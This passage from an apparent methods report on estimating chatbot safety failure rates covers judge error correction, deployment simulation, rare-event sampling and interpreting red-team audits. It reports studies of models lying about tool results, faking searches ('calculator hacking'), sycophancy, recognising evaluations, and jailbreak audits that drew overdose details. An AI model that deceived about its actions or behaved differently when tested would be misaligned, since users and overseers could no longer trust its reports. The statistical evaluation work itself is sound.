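true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows how much the result depends on its specificity.

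| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.44% | 20% |
| 99.7% | 0.22% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 100% |

At a specificity of 99.5%, false alarms would account for every flag. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one input is wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.7%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.29%.

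Researchers need to know very precisely the judge's specificity, which is the share of safe conversations it correctly passes, and they can only find it by having people check the judge's verdicts. If people check 5,000 safe conversations and the judge passes 99.7% of them, the margin of error is still about 0.15 percentage points either way. With that margin, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could be anywhere between about 0.06% and 0.39% when the estimate is 0.22%.

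### Checking the conversations that the judge passed

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. They used a language model to check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as a failure if the user showed these signs and Ash offered no crisis resources, such as a helpline.

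The judge flagged 800 conversations. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, so clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80 and found three in which the user got no crisis resources. Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%. Stamatis and colleagues also report a rate of 0.38%, but that is out of the 800 flagged conversations, many of which were false alarms.

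Neither rate includes failures in conversations the judge did not flag. To look for such failures, clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts. Six involved a risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged those six and five of the other 594, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%.

This check is reassuring but imprecise. Finding no failures in 600 conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a prevalence of up to 0.5%, more than 30 times the 0.015% from the main review. The sample is even less informative about users at risk. If Ash failed 39% of these users, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in six conversations with them.

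The specificity is uncertain too, because its estimate is based on only five errors. At the threshold that Stamatis and colleagues checked, the judge flagged 224 of the December conversations, or 2.24%. Correcting this figure with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate that 1.4% of conversations involved a risk. But the 95% confidence interval for the specificity is 98.1% to 99.7%, and the estimate varies from 0.3% to 1.9% over that range.

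A judge can also miss most of the serious errors. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes, a public information service in Germany. A language model rated 88.6% of the conversations good and only 0.4% inadequate. Specialists reviewed the conversations that the model or unhappy users had flagged and confirmed five critical failures. In one, a user expressed suicidal thoughts soon after a diagnosis and jAImes offered no crisis contacts.

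Two neurologists then read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the model had rated good. Four contained critical errors, such as recommending an inappropriate drug for Parkinson's dementia. If 4% holds for all 1,803, the model rated about 72 conversations with critical errors as good (95% interval 29 to 177). All four errors concerned medication, and a judge without specialist knowledge could easily overlook them.

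When people check random samples of both the flagged and the passed conversations, researchers can estimate prevalence without a separate figure for sensitivity or specificity:

prevalence = share flagged × unsafe share of flagged + share passed × unsafe share of passed

Unsafe conversations that the judge passes are the difficult part to estimate. If a judge flags 0.5% of conversations and people confirm 40% of those as unsafe, the confirmed cases make up 0.2% of all conversations. If people then check 1,000 passed conversations and find none unsafe, missed cases could still make up as much as 0.3% of all conversations, more than the confirmed ones.

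### Published figures for ChatGPT and Claude

The best-known figures about distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
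| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the state of users, not the safety of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. In the terms of the previous section, the table gives exposure but no failure rate, so it doesn't show how many of these people got an unsafe answer.

OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable answers in real use by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. It does not give the old or new rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The absolute rates it gives come from tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use.

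Even the exposure figures are uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that when a condition is very rare, an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones, but published no error rates for its detection system. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the 0.15% of users it flagged would be false alarms.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives both exposure and a failure rate, though for sycophancy, a milder problem. Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these sought personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.54%, or roughly one conversation in 185. This figure excludes sycophancy outside personal guidance, such as flattery about a user's essay or business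 plan.

The same multiplication shows which subjects contribute most to the overall rate. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. But relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they contributed about 3 of the 9 percentage points. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. In an audit with equal numbers of trials on each subject, spirituality would have produced the most.

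Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and people checked only a small subset of its verdicts. The published rate of 9% is not corrected for the judge's errors. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate would be 4.7%.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs or to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, which is a state of the user.

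The word "potential" matters because Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards. They found some cases of apparent harm, such as users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But their main figures estimate how often Claude took part in risky conversations, and the share of users harmed could be much lower.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured this in conversations that users submitted as feedback, which are not a random sample. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. A change in who sends feedback could therefore produce a rising trend even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

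### Forecasting a new model's rates from old conversations

Estimates from real use are normally available only after the harm has happened. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to forecast the rates of unsafe outcomes before a model's release, using a method called deployment simulation. They take a real conversation with the current model, cut it off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with self-harm or lying about what a tool returned. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real answers, so the team can compare the forecast rates with the observed ones.

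The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team improved the method after the model's release but finalized its forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the results as rates per 100,000 answers, except for the rates on difficult prompts, which come from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

| Category | Difficult prompts | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
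|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | No test | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | No test | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Failure rates on the difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the violence prompts was about 1,200 times its rate in real use, but for sexual content the ratio was about 60, so no single conversion factor would work for both. On extremism, the model passed every difficult prompt but still failed in real use.

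Deployment simulation predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink more accurately than the difficult prompts did. In the categories that had difficult prompts, it got the direction right for 12 of the 13 large changes (those of at least 1.5 times), which is the 92% accuracy mentioned in the previous section. The difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the results gave no direction. With only 13 changes, the size of the simulation's advantage is uncertain. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

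The simulation was less successful against the simplest forecast, that each rate will stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company doesn't know before a release which rates will change that much.

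The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

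The simulation may still help discover problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later detected it by running an automated search for new misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

A good match between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that either number is correct, because the same grader produced both. It flagged 3.7 answers per 100,000 for self-harm. Even if its specificity were 99.996%, all of those flags could be false alarms. Williams and colleagues had validated the graders earlier, but they did not correct their rates for grader errors.

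The method has a clear advantage over ordinary tests on evaluation awareness. When GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from tests or real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from every kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within 2.6 times those for real use on all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness.

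Simulation is harder when a model uses tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model more information, including the original session and a copy of the code.

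### Reweighting an audit with usage counts

Auditors without access to conversations can sometimes estimate prevalence by combining the failure rates they measured with published figures on use. They apply the formula from the previous section, multiplying exposure by failure rate for each kind of request.

Mengesha and colleagues used this approach to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people in the United States who raise suicide or self-harm. They started with OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users and assumed it held for all major chatbots throughout 2024 and 2025. They multiplied it by estimated user numbers to get about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

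The estimate assumes a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's results on difficult conversations. This gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

These totals assume that real conversations fail as often as difficult test conversations, which OpenAI warns against assuming. If real conversations failed a tenth as often, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend is more robust than the totals, because the increase would be about 1.7 times at either failure rate. The trend would be wrong if the tests overstated the real failure rate by different factors in the two years. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

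Reweighting corrects the mix of categories but not the mix of requests within each one. Auditors can reduce the remaining error by dividing categories more finely, for example by language, conversation length and how openly the user describes the problem. But they then need a usage count and enough trials for every combination. Three harms in two languages, at three lengths and two levels of openness, make 36 combinations, so running 100 trials of each would take 3,600 in total.

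### Estimating rare answers to a given prompt

An unsafe outcome can be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to that prompt. To study how to measure the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack added, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

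Collecting 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from the altered model and then corrected for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does, then

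estimated risk = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The ratio works like the weights for a test's mix of requests, but it applies to answers instead of prompts.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who tried it 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. If the altered model gives one in half of its tries, the auditor would see about 250 in 500 tries. Harmful answers are then 5,000 times as common as in the original model, so each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 tries, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000. In practice each answer has its own weight, and the estimate is reliable only if the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original.

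In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round refusals. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase.

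They also used their estimates to predict the worst results on paraphrases they had held back, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so they had usually already measured other versions of the same requests. The test does not show that the method would work for new kinds of request.

Estimating prevalence would also require knowing how often each prompt occurs in real use. Angell and colleagues leave that for future work and have so far tested only single messages to models that do not reason before answering. A similar technique could help find rare failures in real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. A simple random sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

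### What outsiders can do

Normally, only the company that runs a chatbot can draw a random sample of its conversations. This form of importance sampling needs the model's weights, so outsiders can apply it only to open models. Outsiders can also reweight audit results using published figures, but the companies decide which figures to publish.

Outsiders can run deployment simulations with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their conversations. Three newer models each answered 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated rates of misbehavior differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the simulations used recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates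 correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

That is a useful result for data two to three years old. But the team could measure these errors only because it knew the real rates. An outsider who ran the same simulation on another company's model would not know whether the estimate was off by a factor of two or twenty. Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning, which the graders used to detect some kinds of deception. Without it, the average error in those categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though this difference could be due to chance.

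Researchers can also recruit users. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, paid 45 people to install a browser extension that sent their ChatGPT and Claude conversations to a second model for checking. Over two weeks, the second model flagged 2,908 of 6,674 answers, or 44%. The extension looked for 14 broad problems, including overconfidence and possible factual errors, and rated only 3% of all answers as high-risk. The 44% is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.4, which were at most about 0.3% of answers in any one category.

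The 44% is also hard to correct for the judge's errors. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled, the judge was right about whether there was a problem 75% of the time. That accuracy could mean a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 61%, in which case the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of about 9%. It could equally mean a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 89%, which gives about 66%. The researchers ran the study to see how people react to warnings, not to measure prevalence, but it shows that researchers can collect real conversations without a company's help.

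The number of answers makes such a study look more precise than it is, because answers to the same person tend to be similar. Each participant accounted for about 148 answers. If answers to the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the 6,674 answers would be about as precise as 800 independent ones.

### Whose conversations the samples leave out

Every one of these estimates comes from a limited set of conversations.

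| Study | Conversations in the sample | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT's Thinking models, with users who let OpenAI use their data | Temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, the API, chats with attached files |
| Sharma and colleagues | Consumer conversations on Claude.ai | The API and other companies' apps |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Users of one mental health chatbot | General chatbots |
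| Lange and colleagues | All users of one Parkinson's service over 129 days | Other services and later versions |
| Elangovan and colleagues | 45 paid American adults who use chatbots for at least an hour a day | Phone apps, occasional users, children |

In the first four studies, people who built or ran the product took part in the research. Lange and colleagues left the decisions about critical errors to neurologists with no ties to the developer or the foundation behind the service. Outsiders still can't repeat any of the four studies without data from the company or operator.

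The judges also work from fixed lists, so a judge looking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour will not count a harm that nobody foresaw, even if the random sample contains it. Williams and colleagues therefore run a separate automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. With 700,000 conversations, they expect the search to find any new kind that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming it never misses one that appears at least ten times.

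People who want to discuss something painful or illegal may be especially likely to use a temporary chat or to stop a company from using their data. If a quarter of conversations were outside the sample and unsafe outcomes were five times as common there, the true prevalence would be twice the published figure.

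## What a clean result and a single failure each show

Auditors can learn a lot from a targeted test even if it doesn't estimate how common failures are. One real failure proves that the tested configuration can fail. If a test finds no failures, auditors can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the mix of requests they tested.

### What one failure proves

In two of six attempts in the Canadian audit, Gemini's app gave overdose details in a story about a fictional 14-year-old. This shows that the app could do this in May and June 2026, even if few users ever ask. The failure rate is still very uncertain. If the six attempts were independent, its 95% confidence interval is 4% to 78%.

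A single failure refutes a company's claim that its product never gives a certain kind of answer, and the company can start fixing the fault without knowing how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their conditions for comparing rates don't apply to it.

How well a reported failure proves that a product can produce an output depends on the evidence that the failure was real. Kaur expresses this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If ε is the chance of reporting a reproduced failure in a product that can't produce the output at all, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the product can produce it by about 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5%.

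Automated judges can make ε large. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every answer and found 48 failures. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Answers flagged | Flags the human rejected | Human-labelled failures missed |
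|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 27 (40%) | 7 of 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 3 of 48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 (18%) | 21 of 48 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 (78%) | 35 of 48 |

Most flags from OpenAI's moderation tool were false alarms, so a single flag is not proof of a failure. Many of these false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Another annotator might have labelled some answers differently, but a person can at least read the flagged transcript before an auditor reports a failure.

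### The rule of three

If a product fails in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder that reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

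If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts causes a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, and the exact formula gives a limit of 63% for three trials without a failure. A product that passed all three trials of one goal in one language in the Canadian audit could therefore still fail more often than not.

The meaning of a clean result also depends on how well the test detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was in any trial with no adverse events, how many patients took part and for how long. If a judge catches a share s of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for n clean prompts rises to about 3/(s × n). The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 failures that Wan and colleagues labelled. At that sensitivity, the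 limit for 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 1.0%. For OpenAI's moderation tool, which caught 13 of the 48, it would be 2.1%.

The limit applies to single attempts, but a determined user can try many times. If each attempt succeeds 0.57% of the time, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 44% chance of at least one success.

For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, in which testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, it could still, at 97.5% confidence, have about a 9% chance of success per attempt at every milestone.

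If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same test results guarantee a chance below 1% for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better in real use than from the prepared states, and the test can't check that assumption.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

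An upper limit doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a less safe one. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is only half as high. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts will find no failures 59.4% of the time. If it fails half as often, the test will find none 77.1% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44% after a clean result.

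Setting Λ₀ equal to a target τ and solving for n gives the approximate sample size:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p/2)

The table gives Kaur's exact figures. A tenfold shift means that a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by ten.

| Higher failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failures | Prompts to keep the chance of no failures below 5% | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
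| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The size of the shift needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

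The same formula gives the lowest rate at which a test of a given size can produce the required shift. If testers can run at most N independent trials, it is

p_min ≈ −2 ln τ / N

Kaur proves that if a harm occurs at a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, no clean benchmark of up to 100,000 trials can meet the standard for even a twofold shift, however varied its prompts. She concludes that in such cases developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. She doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare.

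This limit depends on the chosen standard and budget. The Canadian auditors paid about $42 for 26,000 requests, so cost alone would not keep testers from running more than 100,000. Writing that many independent prompts is probably harder than paying for them. A run of 100,000 with no failures would still show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that mix of prompts is below about 3 in 100,000, which may be enough for some decisions.

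### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

For the same pair of hypotheses, the likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is

Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

A failure is twice as likely in any one trial if the higher rate is true, which accounts for the 2. The other n − 1 trials were clean, which favours the lower rate. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into changes in the odds.

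| Higher failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the higher rate |

In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure does if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and less if it is below. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

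Kaur uses this result against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, but it is easy to misread. A product with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favours the lower rate, just as a clean result does. When a rate is compared with half that rate, one failure favours the higher rate only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is stronger evidence than a failure that points the other way only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

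A reproduced failure is always better evidence than a clean result about whether a product can fail at all. A product that fails once in a million trials would pass almost any feasible test, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from one that can't fail. Kaur warns against comparing a failure's evidence on this question with a clean result's evidence on the failure rate. These are different questions, and comparing across them makes the failure look about 18 times as informative.

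### How many trials an audit really has

All these formulas assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 leaves about 153 effective trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for a proper interval.

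In the Canadian audit, all four failures of Claude's app came from the same goal, which suggests that results cluster strongly by goal. If trials of the same goal always had the same result, the app's 60 trials would give only as much information as ten independent trials.

When a test samples several answers to each prompt, the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer can differ from the share of answers that are harmful. Kaur discusses a test in which Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported four harmful cases. Four prompts out of 328 puts the share of prompts that fail between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. But users see individual answers, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, between 0.2% and 1.2% of the answers were harmful.

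In an adaptive campaign, the attacker chooses each message based on the previous answers. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Steel and colleagues followed this rule and counted each conversation of up to 20 turns as one trial.

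In one test, 405 people were recruited to attack one of Anthropic's filter systems. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. Counting each tester as one campaign gives at most 405 trials, not one for every hour or message. At best, the test shows that fewer than about 0.7% of similar testers would succeed under the same conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-teaming results can depend heavily on who the testers are, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

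### Attacks that even acceptable products fail

An attack that nearly always succeeds may reveal little about which products are acceptable. Kaur asks how often an attack would succeed against a product with unacceptable risk and against one with acceptable risk. The table uses her illustrative rates.

| Success against an unacceptable product | Success against an acceptable product | One success multiplies the odds of "unacceptable" by | One clean campaign divides them by |
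|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

In every row, attacks on an unacceptable product succeed 90% of the time, but a clean result provides anywhere from a lot of evidence to none. A single clean campaign like those in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

A product may be acceptable even if an attack succeeds against it 90% of the time, because the attack may take so much effort that hardly anyone would use it, or the answer may add little to what a search engine provides. Repeated attempts can also hide real differences between products. If an auditor counts an attack as successful when any of 392 attempts works, it will almost certainly succeed against both a product that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 10% of the time.

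The attack in the Canadian audit produced clearly different results on Gemini's API and Claude's. But to use such results as evidence about acceptable risk, the auditors would also have needed to run the attack on products whose risk in real use was already known.

A successful attempt to get a harmful answer from a product proves that a user with the same method can get it too. If the answer is so dangerous that no product should ever give it, one success is enough to fail the product, no matter how many other products also fail.

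### Whether audit findings are a lower bound

Steel and colleagues say readers should treat their findings as a lower bound. Whether that is right depends on what the findings are meant to bound.

The claim is reasonable for what a determined user could obtain. For any given goal,

success rate of the best available attack ≥ success rate of the attack tested

An attacker who can use the auditors' method can do at least as well as they did, and may know a better method. The auditors used one method, stopped after 20 turns and didn't let the simulated user return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal, but a real attacker doesn't have these limits.

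Even so, the measured rate is only an estimate of that lower bound. Chance, false alarms by the judge or discarding unusable trials could have made it too high. The bound also applies only to the ten goals and the product versions that the auditors tested.

The Canadian audit's average failure rate of 35% isn't a lower bound on how often ordinary users encounter harm. The audit would have had the same results even if no real user ever asked for any of the ten harmful outputs, and the prevalence of those outputs could then be zero. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 show that failure rates can be much higher on difficult prompts than in real use, so the 35% is probably far above the share of real conversations that end in one of these outputs. It isn't an upper bound on all harm either, because products can also cause harms that the auditors didn't test.

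Steel and colleagues similarly call the disagreement between repeated trials a lower bound on how unpredictable a product is for a user. More repeats would have exposed more disagreements, but some of the disagreement arose because the simulated user's messages changed between trials. The auditors acknowledge that they would have to replay identical messages to measure the product's own inconsistency, which could be lower than the disagreement they observed.

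### What identical tests show about two products

Testing two products in the same way rules out some explanations for a gap between them, such as different goals or a different number of attempts. Detecting a very large gap then takes few trials. With failure rates of 62% and 2%, like those of Gemini's and Claude's APIs, ten independent trials of each product would usually be enough. Detecting a small gap between low failure rates takes far more. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

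Large gaps are also more likely to hold when the judge changes. When Wan and colleagues compared two attacks, all eight judges rated the same one more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points. When they compared two models under the weaker attack, the human labels gave almost equal failure rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%). A study that used only one of these judges could therefore have found either model safer, depending on which judge it used.

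The much wider gap between Claude's API and Gemini's is strong evidence that, on these goals and through the same broker, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted these attacks better than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

We can conclude that one product is safer in general only if we also assume that the products would rank the same with other goals, users and settings. We can partly check this assumption for the goals in the audit. Claude's API failed only once, so it did no worse than Gemini's on at least nine of the ten goals. Reweighting the goals could reverse the order only if Gemini's API never failed on the remaining goal and that goal had most of the weight.

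The comparison between Claude's app and Meta AI depends much more on how the goals are weighted. All four of Claude's failures were on the goal about intimate images, compared with two of Meta AI's three, so Claude's app looks worse if that goal gets a lot of weight and slightly better if it gets very little.

Reweighting the ten goals cannot show how models would do on untested ones. Rankings can change from one test to another, as they did on the agent benchmarks, where Grok was the least safe model on two and the safest on a third. A ranking is more likely to hold generally when the gap between models is large, appears on many different goals and persists when other auditors use other attacks.

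Steel and colleagues argue that the resistant products "prove the gap is a fixable design choice, not a technical limit". Claude's result does prove that a widely used chatbot can resist these attacks almost every time. But the auditors didn't measure how many harmless requests each product refused, so their results can't show how much that resistance hinders ordinary users, or whether Google could match it without making Gemini less useful.

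## Designing and reporting audits whose results reach further

Auditors can make their results apply more widely by testing more configurations, languages and harms, but with a fixed budget they can run fewer trials of each.

### Two ways to spend 600 trials

Suppose a chatbot comes in many configurations, which differ in account type, region, memory settings and access route. Their failure rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One auditor picks a configuration at random and sends it 600 prompts. Another picks ten at random and sends 60 prompts to each. All the prompts are different, and each counts as one trial. The table gives margins of error at 95% confidence.

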